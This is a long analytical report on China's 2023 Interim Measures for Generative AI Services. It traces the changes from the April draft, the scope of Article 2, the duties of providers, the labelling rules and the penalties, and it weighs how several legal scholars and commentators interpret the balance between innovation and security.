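# Zuo Xiaodong's commentary on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

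## Zuo Xiaodong, the commentary and the 2023 rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are China's first rules specifically for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting and issued the rules jointly with six other agencies. It published them on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in China. Chinese regulators often publish signed commentaries in which specialists explain new rules of this kind. Zuo Xiaodong (左晓栋), a specialist in cybersecurity policy and standards, has written for the CAC's publications.

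### Zuo Xiaodong

Zuo's best-documented work concerns the rules on sending data abroad. In *CAC's supreme data security confidence* (2024), the policy research firm Trivium China called Zuo "one of the key architects" of China's cross-border data security framework. Trivium was discussing an article Zuo had co-written for the CAC's own magazine, which argued that China's system for securing such data flows works and is superior. In July 2021, while the CAC was reviewing the ride-hailing company Didi, a newspaper interviewed Zuo as an expert from the China Information Security Research Institute. Zuo said the review centred on the risk of important data leaving the country.

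Neither of these items concerns generative AI, but they show Zuo helping to build a framework and then defending it in the regulator's magazine. Zuo is therefore not a detached observer, which would matter in weighing anything Zuo wrote about the CAC's rules. No institutional page found for this report confirms Zuo's post in 2023 or documents any role in drafting or advising on AI rules.

Fourteen web searches found no commentary by Zuo on the Interim Measures. The searches paired Zuo's name, in Chinese and English, with the title of the rules, the Chinese term for an expert interpretation, employers and related topics. They did not cover news collections, preprints or Wikipedia, so they may have missed one. The title, date, length and argument of any such commentary are therefore unknown, and this report cannot fairly attribute any view of the Interim Measures to Zuo. The interpretations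 below come from the CAC and other commentators.

### What an expert interpretation is

An expert interpretation (专家解读) is a signed commentary in which a scholar or specialist explains a new Chinese rule. The regulator that issued the rule often publishes the commentary, and local governments repost it. For example, the Mengcheng county government website carries one by Jiang Yan (蒋艳), *健全数据安全法律制度 筑牢网络数据安全防线*, on a State Council regulation about network data security. Jiang begins with the regulation's purposes and praises how the government made it. In the first section, on the regulation's significance, Jiang quotes Xi Jinping on the importance of cybersecurity, then presents the regulation as a way of carrying out the data laws China already had.

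Such a commentary has no legal force. Under the State Council's regulation on how ministries make rules, the power to interpret a rule formally belongs to the body that made it, in this case the seven agencies that issued the Interim Measures, and that body must approve any formal interpretation. An essay by a professor or a researcher does not qualify, even if it appears on the regulator's website. In administrative cases, courts base their decisions on laws and higher regulations and only "refer to" ministerial rules such as the Interim Measures, so a commentary on those rules cannot bind a court.

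An expert interpretation is still useful evidence of how the authorities want the public and companies to understand a rule, because a regulator chooses which commentaries to publish and is unlikely to choose one that reads the rule in a way it dislikes. It is a poor guide to how strictly they will enforce the rule or what they argued about while drafting it. The genre is also formulaic, so readers can easily mistake official phrasing for the commentator's own opinion. They can reduce this risk by comparing the commentary with the legal text and the regulator's own explanation, and looking for points that appear only in the commentary.

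### From the April draft to the final text

The CAC released a first draft for public comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft), less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023), told its clients that the draft would place several compliance requirements on providers and that comments were due by 10 May. The legal scholar Kawashima Fujio (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as pre-emptive and very strongly regulatory, covering everything from development to the finished service.

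An executive meeting of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the rules on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed. The official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), opens with an order of 10 July that bears the names of seven agency heads. Zhuang Rongwen signed for the CAC. The others headed the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. According to the order, these six agencies agreed to the text that the CAC had approved. The order does not date their agreement, so it is hard to tell from it whether any wording changed between 23 May and 10 July.

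The web version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) is time-stamped 3 p.m. on 13 July. Some accounts in English, such as Sun and Zeng's guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, give 10 July as the date of issue. Both dates are right, because the order is dated 10 July and was published on 13 July. Companies had 33 days after publication before the rules took effect.

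The final text, released in July, added the word "interim" (暂行) to the April draft's title. The word signals that the government expects to revise the rules, but they have no expiry date. Commentators agree on the general direction of the other changes. Kawashima calls the final version a sharp turn towards accommodating innovation. Cai Peng of Zhong Lun compared the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) and judged the final duties more restrained and the regulator's attitude more encouraging.

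Article 1 complicates that picture a little. The April draft gave a single purpose, the healthy development and well-regulated use of generative AI, and named the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the legal basis. In July the drafters added the Science and Technology Progress Law, which fits a turn towards innovation, but they also added the aims of protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Because these changes broadened the article towards both innovation and protection, the case for a softer text has to rest on the duties in later articles.

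### Structure, terms and present status

The Interim Measures have 24 articles in five chapters. The first chapter (Articles 1 to 4) sets out their purposes, scope and general principles. The second (Articles 5 to 8) covers the development of the technology, including support for innovation and requirements for training data. The third (Articles 9 to 15) regulates the service itself, including most of the provider's dealings with users. The fourth (Articles 16 to 21) covers supervision, inspection and penalties. The fifth (Articles 22 to 24) contains definitions, a provision on licences and foreign investment, and the effective date.

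SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, classes the Measures as China's first departmental rules on the supply and use of generative AI. Departmental rules rank below the laws of the National People's Congress and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Earlier provisions on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and other synthetic media, already covered some of the technology and had been in force since January 2023.

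The 2023 rules define generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. A provider is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Graded regulation (分类分级监管) is supervision that varies with the type and risk of a service.

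Article 17 applies to services with "opinion or mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning that they can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These services need a security assessment, which checks their risks and safeguards, and an algorithm filing, in which the provider registers details of its algorithm with the CAC under rules from 2022. Model filing is a separate review and registration of public generative AI services that developed in practice after the Measures took effect.

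Even the official press could get these definitions wrong. In a People's Daily article from 24 July, *China issues new rules on generative AI*, Jin (2023) described generative AI as technology that produces text, images, voices, videos, code and other content "based on algorithms, models and rules". That definition comes from the April draft, and the drafters had replaced it in the final text, which refers to models and related techniques and no longer mentions code by name. The mistake probably misled nobody about the main point of the rules, but it is a reason to check any summary from that month against the articles of the Measures.

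The Measures appear to still be in force in late 2026. Two undated guides that were online in August 2026 treat them as current law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* includes generative AI services in the present framework, alongside newer rules on labelling AI-generated content and on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate human personality. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* names the Measures as a key regulation and adds that China has not yet enacted a law aimed directly at AI. These guides are good evidence that the Measures have not lapsed, but weaker evidence that their text is unchanged since 2023, which remains unconfirmed.

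One of the laws the Measures are based on has changed. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reproduces a decision of 28 October 2025 by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. The decision added to the Cybersecurity Law an article on state support for basic AI research and for key technologies such as algorithms. The drafters of the Measures had no equivalent provision on AI in national law in 2023, but amending the Cybersecurity Law does not by itself change the Measures.

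### The CAC's own explanation

The CAC explained the Measures in a set of questions and answers, which a police website in the city of Fushun reposted as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Asked why it had made the rules, the CAC first gave a political reason, that they carried out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership. It quoted Xi's remarks to a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, about valuing the development of general AI, building an environment for innovation and guarding against risks. Xi chaired that meeting on 28 April 2023, seventeen days after the draft was released, so his remarks there cannot have prompted the decision to regulate. They could have influenced the revision, and their emphasis on innovation fits the way the text changed, but the CAC did not make that connection in its answer.

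The next reason the CAC gave was an "urgent need" to promote the healthy development of generative AI. Here it also named harms, which were false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination. It promised both specific measures to promote the technology and basic standards for services. The last reason was that the Measures put into practice the four laws named in Article 1.

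The CAC's answers on scope and principles follow Articles 2 and 3 almost word for word. They restate the limit to services for the public in China, the equal weight of development and security, and the promise of "inclusive and prudent" and graded regulation, so a commentator who repeats these phrases is repeating the law. The answers also give little indication of how the CAC would settle a borderline case. The CAC gave a full account of its motives, but its answer on the background to the rules doesn't mention the April draft or the reasons for changing it. Readers have to get that history from people like Cai and Kawashima, who compared the versions.

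In a newspaper forum from the same summer, one commentator went beyond the official line while keeping its tone. Li Aijun (李爱君), Yao Jia (姚佳) and Ou Zhijian (欧智坚) (2023) each gave a view of the rules in *新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善*, written for the opinion pages of Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. Li starts close to the CAC's account, treating healthy development as the central aim and citing the phrases from Article 3 as proof of a supportive approach. Li then argues that the drafters had lightened the provider's duty to be transparent about its algorithms, and that Article 14 works something like a "safe harbour".

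A safe harbour is a provision that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Li reads this to mean that a provider that complies is acting lawfully. That would be valuable to companies, since no provider can guarantee that its model will never produce something illegal. But the passage Li quotes only sets out the provider's duties. It does not rule out a penalty for the original content if the provider fulfils them, and neither did the CAC in its answers on the background, scope and principles of the rules. The safe harbour is Li's inference, and a company that relied on it would depend on the regulator choosing not to penalise it.

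## Which services the rules cover, and the stated balance of innovation and security

Article 2 defines which services the Interim Measures cover. The drafters rewrote it between April and July 2023 and also added Article 3, on the balance between innovation and security.

### Article 2 in April and in July

The April draft applied to anyone who researched, developed or used generative AI products to provide services to the public in China. The drafters later removed "research and develop" (研发) from that provision, as Cai's side-by-side comparison shows. The provision now covers only the use of the technology to provide the public with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content.

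Two new paragraphs follow. Under one, any separate state rules on using these services for news publishing, film and television production, or artistic creation take precedence. The other exempts industry associations, companies, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies and similar organisations that develop or apply the technology but do not offer a generative AI service to the public in China.

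The change is smaller than it looks, because the draft already applied only to services aimed at the public, so a purely internal tool was arguably outside it too. But a developer could not be sure, because the draft named development first and could have covered a model still being built for eventual release. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a client note for the law firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) trace the final text's revisions to public feedback. In the Chinese version, they say the exemption greatly reduces the compliance burden while a model is in development and reassures companies that want to use AI services for their own work. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that organisations were expected to use generative AI widely in-house, and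 treating those tools like public ones would only slow adoption.

The rules still cover some development work. Article 7 requires providers to train on lawfully sourced data and to use lawfully sourced foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Article 8 requires them to write clear rules for labelling data during research and development. Because both duties fall on providers, a laboratory can train a model without being bound by them until it opens the model to the public. The Measures do not specify whether Article 7 then applies to training that has already finished. A cautious developer would assume that it does, since Article 19 lets regulators ask a provider where its training data came from.

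### Four cases

A company that gives its employees an AI assistant for drafting emails and searching internal files is exempt, whether it built the model or bought access to one, because it uses the technology without serving the public. Its supplier may not be exempt, because Article 22 counts organisations that offer generative AI through a programming interface as providers, and no article defines "the public".

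Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, argue that the public includes businesses, and that the test is whether the users are "indeterminate subjects", meaning they are not fixed in advance. They base this on the Criminal Law's offence of illegally taking deposits from the public and on a Guangzhou regulation on public participation in rule-making. The analogy is reasonable but far from settled, since neither source concerns AI. If they are right, a supplier that sells access to any company that signs up is a provider, while one that builds a system for a single client probably isn't. It is also unclear whether the rules would apply if the company opened its assistant to contractors, franchisees or the staff of a sister company.

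A university that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory is exempt as well. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is harder to classify. Offering a download may not count as providing a service that generates content, but anyone who downloads the model can build such a service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* warned that the April draft was likely to cause compliance problems for open-source work, and the July text does not mention open source.

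The university still has other rules to follow. Kawashima points out that China's 2021 ethical norms for AI apply to everyone who researches, supplies or uses the technology, including the organisations that Article 2 exempts. Ten agencies led by the science ministry then issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect in December 2023. These make universities, research institutes and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. They also require outside experts to review some projects again, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes. A university could therefore need an ethics review for a chatbot that it never offers to the public.

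Public chatbots clearly fall within Article 2, which sets no minimum number of users and makes no exception for free services. Asian Legal Business reported that eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their large models to the Chinese public in late August 2023, the first to do so after registering under the Measures. Article 2 also covers narrow tools because it has no exception for harmless subjects, so the provider of a travel planner open to the public would still have the ordinary duties. Abiri and Huang suggest that the regulation may not apply to a tool that only plans trips, but they infer this from Article 17, which requires security assessments for a narrower set of services.

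The rules also cover foreign models offered to users in China, because coverage depends on where the users are, not where the company is. A Chinese company that serves only users abroad is therefore outside the rules. Article 20, which is new in the final text, requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against services from abroad that break Chinese law or the Measures, which presumably means blocking them.

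It is much less clear whether a foreign company could comply and then operate openly. Kawashima has found no published rule that bans services from abroad, and notes that Article 20 presupposes them, which suggests they are not banned outright. Kawashima nevertheless thinks an unofficial ban exists. Before the April draft, the authorities reportedly told the large technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to stop users reaching ChatGPT through their platforms. In January 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Apple could not offer its AI features in China because the government in effect prohibited foreign AI.

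On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), also of Han Kun, quote the notice in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. It cited the earlier provisions on deep synthesis and told developers that they lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. The Interim Measures took effect two weeks later. This often-cited episode shows that foreign models faced obstacles, but it is weaker evidence about the Measures than it seems, because the removals were not an application of Article 2 or Article 20.

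A Chinese company that builds a public app on a foreign model is plainly a provider, but the Measures do not explain whether such a model has a "lawful source" under Article 7. They also do not explain whether a foreign company serves the public in China if it blocks Chinese users but some get through.

### Article 3 and the promises on innovation

Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to combining innovation promotion with governance by law. It also provides for effective measures to encourage generative AI and for supervision that is graded and "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎).

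"Inclusive and prudent" roughly means giving a new industry room to grow while watching for harm. According to Kawashima's account of Chinese antitrust policy, an approach under that name left the big internet platforms almost free of antitrust enforcement before the end of 2020. The leadership then changed course, and in 2021 regulators moved hard against Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. By the spring of 2022, with the economy weakening, policy had swung back towards growth. The phrase is therefore a fair guide to the regulators' attitude at a given time, but it did not protect the platforms when that attitude changed.

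The Measures leave most graded regulation for later and contain no list of risk levels. Article 16 requires the authorities to write graded rules or guidance that suit the technology and its use in different sectors and are compatible with innovation, but it sets no deadline. The main distinction already in the text is Article 17's test of whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public.

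Articles 5 and 6 set out what the state wants to encourage. Article 5, which is entirely new, supports using generative AI across all industries to produce "positive, healthy" content, and cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies on innovation, data and risk prevention. Article 6 expands an article in the April draft that already supported domestic algorithms and frameworks. The drafters added chips to that list, and a paragraph promoting AI infrastructure, shared training-data platforms, the sharing of computing power and the orderly opening of public data.

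The April version also encouraged "priority" use of secure and trustworthy software, tools, computing and data. Kawashima explains that Chinese procurement policy often uses the phrase "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) to favour domestic products. In July the drafters softened the wording by dropping "priority", but they extended the preference for domestic technology by adding chips to this list as well.

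Companies cannot enforce the promises in Articles 5 and 6, which use verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "promote" and name no budget, responsible agency or timetable. A start-up that fails to get computing power or public data has no claim under Article 6. The CAC would not be the main body providing this support anyway, because promoting AI is the job of other authorities, such as the science and industry ministries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Articles 7 and 8 are in the same chapter but impose binding duties on providers, and Article 21 provides penalties for breaking them. The exemption in Article 2 is the only concession to innovation in these opening articles that applies automatically, so an organisation that meets its terms is outside the Measures regardless of regulators' attitudes.

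Several Chinese experts and officials nonetheless saw a real change of approach. Liang Zheng, deputy director of a science policy institute at Tsinghua University, said in Science and Technology Daily's *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023) that regulators were adopting a more flexible method. Yin, another expert quoted in the article, saw a shift towards a "service-oriented government" that works with providers. China Daily (2023) reported that in August Sui Jing, head of the industry ministry's cybersecurity administration, called innovation a fundamental driving force. That emphasis is notable coming from a security official, but remarks like these are evidence of intentions and reveal little about enforcement.

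### Three readings of the balance

Legal scholars outside the government disagree about how the Measures balance innovation and security, partly because they use different baselines. Kawashima compares the Measures with the April draft, while Abiri and Huang are more concerned with the burden the rules add, which can remain even if the final text is much softer than the draft. Angela Zhang, then at the University of Hong Kong, compares the Measures with the common belief that Chinese regulation holds the industry back.

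Kawashima's case for a sharp turn towards innovation begins with opposition to the draft. About two weeks after its release, a Baidu vice-president argued at a conference hosted by Renmin University that a duty to generate accurate content conflicted with how the technology works, and that regulators should at first concentrate on illegal uses. An engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry made a similar objection. The Politburo meeting of 28 April then put development and innovation ahead of risk. Kawashima sees the result in the final wording, including the new exemption, Article 3 and several softened duties. Kawashima also notes that the CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final rules, and Article 16 now recognises the powers of other departments.

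Kawashima infers from this a struggle inside the Party and government between those who wanted faster AI development and the CAC, which Kawashima describes as the government arm of the Party's propaganda apparatus. The textual evidence is strong. Jia and Wang (2023) reached the same view on the day of publication, calling the rules much more supportive than expected and noting that Premier Li Qiang had given the big technology companies a public boost the day before.

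The account of the struggle is less certain, because Kawashima only conjectures that other departments pushed back. The ministries may instead have added their signatures just because they wanted "a seat at AI regulation", as The China Project put it. Kawashima also dates the turn to the six weeks before the CAC approved the text on 23 May. If the other agencies changed the wording after that, the turn was slower than Kawashima suggests. Kawashima does not think that innovation won outright. The Measures keep plenty of room for controlling opinion, through socialist values, content producers' responsibilities and security assessment, and Kawashima calls the result a point of equilibrium between competing interests.

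Abiri and Huang reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that China made a cautious decision, mainly for domestic political reasons, to slow generative AI down, and that this gives the rest of the world time to think about regulation. Their main evidence is the liability that providers face. The Measures often require "effective measures" without listing technical steps or excusing a provider that took reasonable care. They say effectiveness is usually judged by results in Chinese law, which gives providers a strong reason to be extremely careful. They also cite the Measures' reach over foreign companies, and a pattern in which the Chinese state first tolerates a new internet business and later moves to prevention and control.

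Abiri and Huang also compare Xi's remarks at the April Politburo meeting with a 2018 Politburo session on AI, where by their account he did not speak of preventing and controlling risk. They see a shift to caution. Kawashima disagrees, counting two clauses for development and one for risk in the April remarks. Both observations can be true, so the remarks are weak evidence for either view.

The claim of a deliberate slowdown has bigger problems. Some of the evidence fits the April draft better than the final text. Abiri and Huang write that providers must guarantee truthful output and prevent any users from becoming dependent, but the final July version calls for improved accuracy and limits the duty to prevent dependence to minors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the regulators narrowed the scope and relaxed several standards. They also read the rules on foreign services as partly protectionist,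 making room for domestic alternatives, which is inconsistent with wanting less generative AI.

Later events do not suggest a lasting slowdown either. Kawashima reports that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, and that observers rated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as comparable to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Development might have been even faster without the rules, but a slowdown would be a side effect, not proof that the drafters intended one. Abiri and Huang are more persuasive on the parts of the text that grew stricter. The drafters added Article 20 and extended the general obligations in Article 4 to cover users of generative AI services as well as providers.

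*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, offers the best explanation of the articles that bind nobody. It applies the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that law has "expressive" power, meaning that it can change behaviour by sending signals and coordinating people, independently of any penalty. On this view, the government uses Articles 3, 5 and 6 to signal to investors, ministries and local governments that AI has official backing. A promise to share computing power can't be enforced in court, but it could still lead a city government to build a data centre. Zhang (2023) said more bluntly in a newspaper column, *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, that the government was actively trying to bolster the industry.

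Zhang also explains why the state would hold back. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The economy was in a slump in 2023, and American export controls on chips had intensified the rivalry with the United States. Harms such as bias, job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet become a serious threat to political stability. Zhang warns that this leniency may leave regulation lagging behind the technology until there are accidents or even disasters.

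Zhang's claim that the Measures offer the public little protection is harder to accept from the text alone, which includes rules on personal data, complaints and minors. Several of these rules restate duties in existing laws, which supports the claim, but how much they protect anyone depends on enforcement. Zhang also recognises that fear of losing control over public discourse has driven China's early regulation of AI, and that the required security assessment amounts to a licence before launch.

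That fear may best explain where the drafters drew the line in Article 2. The exemption depends on whether the public can use a model, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. Even a very powerful model is exempt while it stays inside a company, but a trivial image generator is covered as soon as it is open to the public. Kawashima treats the exemption as a victory for supporters of innovation, whereas Abiri and Huang see in it a growing focus on political risk. Kawashima's reading better explains why the scope narrowed. But Abiri and Huang seem to be right about the choice of test, since drafters who mainly wanted to prevent accidents would hardly have chosen public access.

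## What providers must do

Most of a provider's duties are in Articles 7 to 15, which run roughly from training data to the handling of illegal output. Article 4 adds general limits on content. The table shows both versions of the duties that changed most, translated from Cai's side-by-side comparison.

| Duty | April draft | Final text | Effect for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve the data in these respects | May train on imperfect data while working to improve it |
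| Accuracy of output | Generated content should be true and accurate | Take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability | May offer a model that sometimes makes mistakes |
| Retraining after a violation | Within three months, prevent the model from generating the content again | Correct the problem through measures such as further training | May choose another remedy, with no fixed deadline |
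| Identity checks | Require users' real identity information under the Cybersecurity Law | No such article | May skip the check unless another rule requires it |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from their inputs and usage | No such ban | May profile users within the limits of personal information law |
| The draft's own penalties | For refusal to correct or serious cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | For the same cases, suspension only | Faces no fine unless another law sets one |

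### Training data and annotation

A large model learns from far more text than anyone can check, so no developer could have given the guarantee the draft required. The final wording lets regulators judge a provider's efforts, such as filtering and sampling, although the word "effective" still gives them reason to look at results.

The drafters changed the copyright rule in a similar way. The April draft barred training data that contained infringing content, so one pirated book in a huge collection of web pages would have broken the rule. The final version forbids providers to infringe other people's rights, but leaves it to copyright law whether training on a copyrighted book does so. Article 7 also extends the draft's lawful-source requirement to cover foundation models as well as data, so a start-up that builds on another company's model has to consider where that model came from.

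The rule on personal information hardly changed. Both versions require consent or another legal ground, which is difficult for a company that has collected millions of web pages and cannot ask everyone named in them. Zhang Xinbao (2024), a law professor at Renmin University, proposed a solution in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*. Zhang would interpret the purpose for which public information was disclosed broadly enough to allow training. Providers would still need consent to use non-public information, but under more flexible rules on notice and purpose. Zhang was still making this case more than a year after the Measures took effect, which suggests that the final text had not solved the problem.

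The final Measures expanded the duties on data annotation, which means marking examples for a model to learn from, for instance by recording which of two answers is better. The draft covered only annotation by hand, and required clear rules, training for the annotators and spot checks. Article 8 of the final version is not limited to manual work, so it seems to cover cases where one model labels data for another. The drafters also added quality assessments, supervision of the annotators and training in respect for the law.

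### Responsibility for content and duties to users

Article 9 gives the provider the responsibilities of a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). According to Zhong Lun's (2024) analysis of ChatGPT, earlier provisions on online content prohibit a producer from making, copying or publishing illegal information. A producer must also guard against material that is merely undesirable, such as vulgar content or incitement to regional discrimination. Platforms have separate duties, including account management, content review and real-time checks. Zhong Lun concludes that a service like ChatGPT combines the two roles, so its provider has to manage content both as a producer and as a platform.

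This puts a chatbot company in a harder position than a social network, which can usually point to the user who wrote a post. The final text leaves some room for providers to share responsibility with users. The April draft made the provider responsible as producer of whatever its product generated. The July text replaced this with a duty to bear a producer's responsibility "in accordance with law", and required a service agreement with registered users setting out both sides' rights and duties. The consulting firm PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, saw more attention to balancing responsibility between providers and users, though a service agreement does not bind a regulator.

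Removing the identity checks also changed less than the table suggests. The deep synthesis provisions, which cover many of the same services, still require providers to verify users' real identities and to stop unverified users from publishing, so for most public chatbots the drafters had only removed a duplicate requirement.

Article 10 requires providers to publish whom their service is for and what it is meant to do, and to guide users towards rational and lawful use. It also requires "effective" measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. Li praises this for strengthening the protection of minors, but the draft already required "appropriate" measures for all users, including minors, so only the standard became stricter for them.

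Article 11 protects what users type and the records of their use. The draft banned providers from sharing inputs with others unless a law provided otherwise, while the final text bans only illegal sharing. A provider with a valid legal basis could therefore send conversations to a contractor for analysis. In exchange, the drafters prohibited the collection of unnecessary personal information. The draft required providers to handle people's requests to correct or delete their personal information, and the final text adds requests to see, copy or supplement it.

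### Labelling

Article 12 requires providers to label images, videos and other generated content in line with the deep synthesis provisions. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued detailed measures on labelling AI-generated content. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that a mandatory national standard accompanied the measures, which would take effect on 1 September 2025.

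Explicit labels are those users can readily notice, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. Implicit labels are information in the file's data that users would not easily notice. Under the measures, which Zhejiang A&F University reposted as *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, a provider of generated text can put a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, or display a prominent one in the interface around the text. Platforms that distribute content must verify, disclose and preserve labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

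*专家解读|以内容标识化解治理困境,筑牢“人工智能+”行动安全底座*, an expert interpretation on Huanqiu (2025), defends the labeling system. It argues that models can now imitate the style of authoritative media or particular people, and that generated content spreads across platforms and borders, making its source hard to trace. Labels are meant to help people identify the content, trace it and hold someone accountable for it. The commentary also warns that people can easily alter and recombine such content in bulk. This strengthens the case for labels but also exposes a weakness in the scheme, because altering content may remove an implicit label.

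The law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* supports labelling in principle but criticises the drafting. It finds that the measures give overlapping duties to different parties, set uneven standards and provide no remedies. On that view, a photographer whose picture a platform wrongly marks as AI-generated has no clear way under the measures to get the label removed. The article also finds that it is hard to determine how a missing label affects liability when generated content infringes someone's rights.

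### Complaints and illegal content

Article 15 requires providers to offer an accessible way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome. Providers set the response times themselves. A complaint is also one of the most likely ways for a provider to learn that its model has produced something illegal, which is when Article 14 applies.

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot for a speech about a region's history, and the model writes a passage inciting separatism, which Article 4 forbids. The user shares the conversation and a reader complains. Under Article 14, the provider must promptly stop generating the content, stop transmitting it and remove it. It might block the request and similar ones, disable the shared link and delete the copies it holds. It must also correct the problem. The article mentions further training only as an example, so a better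 filter might be enough. The provider must then report to the "relevant competent authorities", but Article 14 does not specify which authority, how soon, or whether trivial cases must be reported.

If a user deliberately uses the chatbot for illegal activity, the provider must also act against that user. It can issue a warning, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, and it must keep records and report the matter. The draft provided only for suspension or termination. It also covered breaches of business ethics and social morality, such as spam and online hype, whereas the final text covers only illegal activity.

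Under the April draft, the provider would have had three months to make sure the model did not produce the separatist passage again. That would have been very hard to prove, because users can reword a request in endless ways. The draft's duty applied to any output that broke the rules, and since those rules required accurate content, an ordinary factual error such as a wrong date could have triggered retraining. Under the Interim Measures, a provider no longer has to retrain its model over such an error, but it has a new duty to report. Under the draft, the company could have fixed the passage without telling anyone.

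### Li's safe harbour and the penalties

Li's view that Article 14 works like a safe harbour has some support. The article sets out a procedure for dealing with illegal content, so the drafters evidently expected models to produce it occasionally. Article 21 also supports Li's view. Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. They can suspend the service only if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. PwC reads this as a preference for first guiding companies to correct problems. A provider that has promptly followed Article 14 is therefore much less likely to face suspension.

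Li goes further than the text does, though. Article 4 forbids generating the separatist passage, and Article 21 provides penalties for breaking any of the Measures. The provider in the example has arguably broken the rules before it learns of the passage, and its report then gives the authorities the evidence. Safe harbours in internet law also usually protect companies that host other people's material, while Article 9 treats the provider as the producer.

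Chinese scholars have looked for similar protection in civil law. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, complains that China's governance documents do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service, which makes it hard to decide which copyright rules apply. Xiong would treat generative AI platforms as service providers and extend the existing safe harbour to them by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably reproduced infringing content, the platform could be required to change the model's parameters. Zhang Xinbao would let a provider sued over personal information defend itself by showing that it had met the regulators' requirements. Both proposals concern liability in lawsuits and do not settle what a regulator may do, but they would be less necessary if the Measures already contained a general exemption.

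The removal of the draft's own fines is also a smaller concession than it appears. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws, and the Personal Information Protection Law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan would have meant little to a company like Baidu. Its removal matters mainly for duties that carry no penalty under other laws, which may include publishing response times for complaints. Companies probably benefit more from the removal of the authorities' power to terminate a service, although Article 21 sets no limit on how long a suspension can last. Police penalties and criminal prosecution remain possible.

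### Whether a model can comply

The content duties are arguably too broad for any language model to meet with certainty. A model generates text from statistical patterns, so its provider can make forbidden answers rare but cannot rule them out. Zhong Lun traces bad output to errors and bias in the training data, designers' biases and weak filtering, and no provider can eliminate all of these.

The categories in Article 4 are also vague. In July the drafters expanded the list to include content that harms the national image, which could cover a great deal of ordinary criticism. They also made the list more precise in places by removing content that "may disrupt economic and social order", narrowing "false information" to "false and harmful information", and tying the list to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

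The best reply is that the drafters took the limits of the technology into account. They asked for better accuracy instead of perfection, allowed for differences between services, and set out what to do when a model fails. Duan and colleagues consider the final text more tolerant of a technology that is still immature. Ou Zhijian, a Tsinghua associate professor and co-founder of a technology company, wrote with Li that the threat of enforcement helps companies recognise the red lines and block illegal content on their own initiative. A company can also reduce its risk by having its chatbot refuse sensitive subjects altogether, but the chatbot will then refuse many harmless questions.

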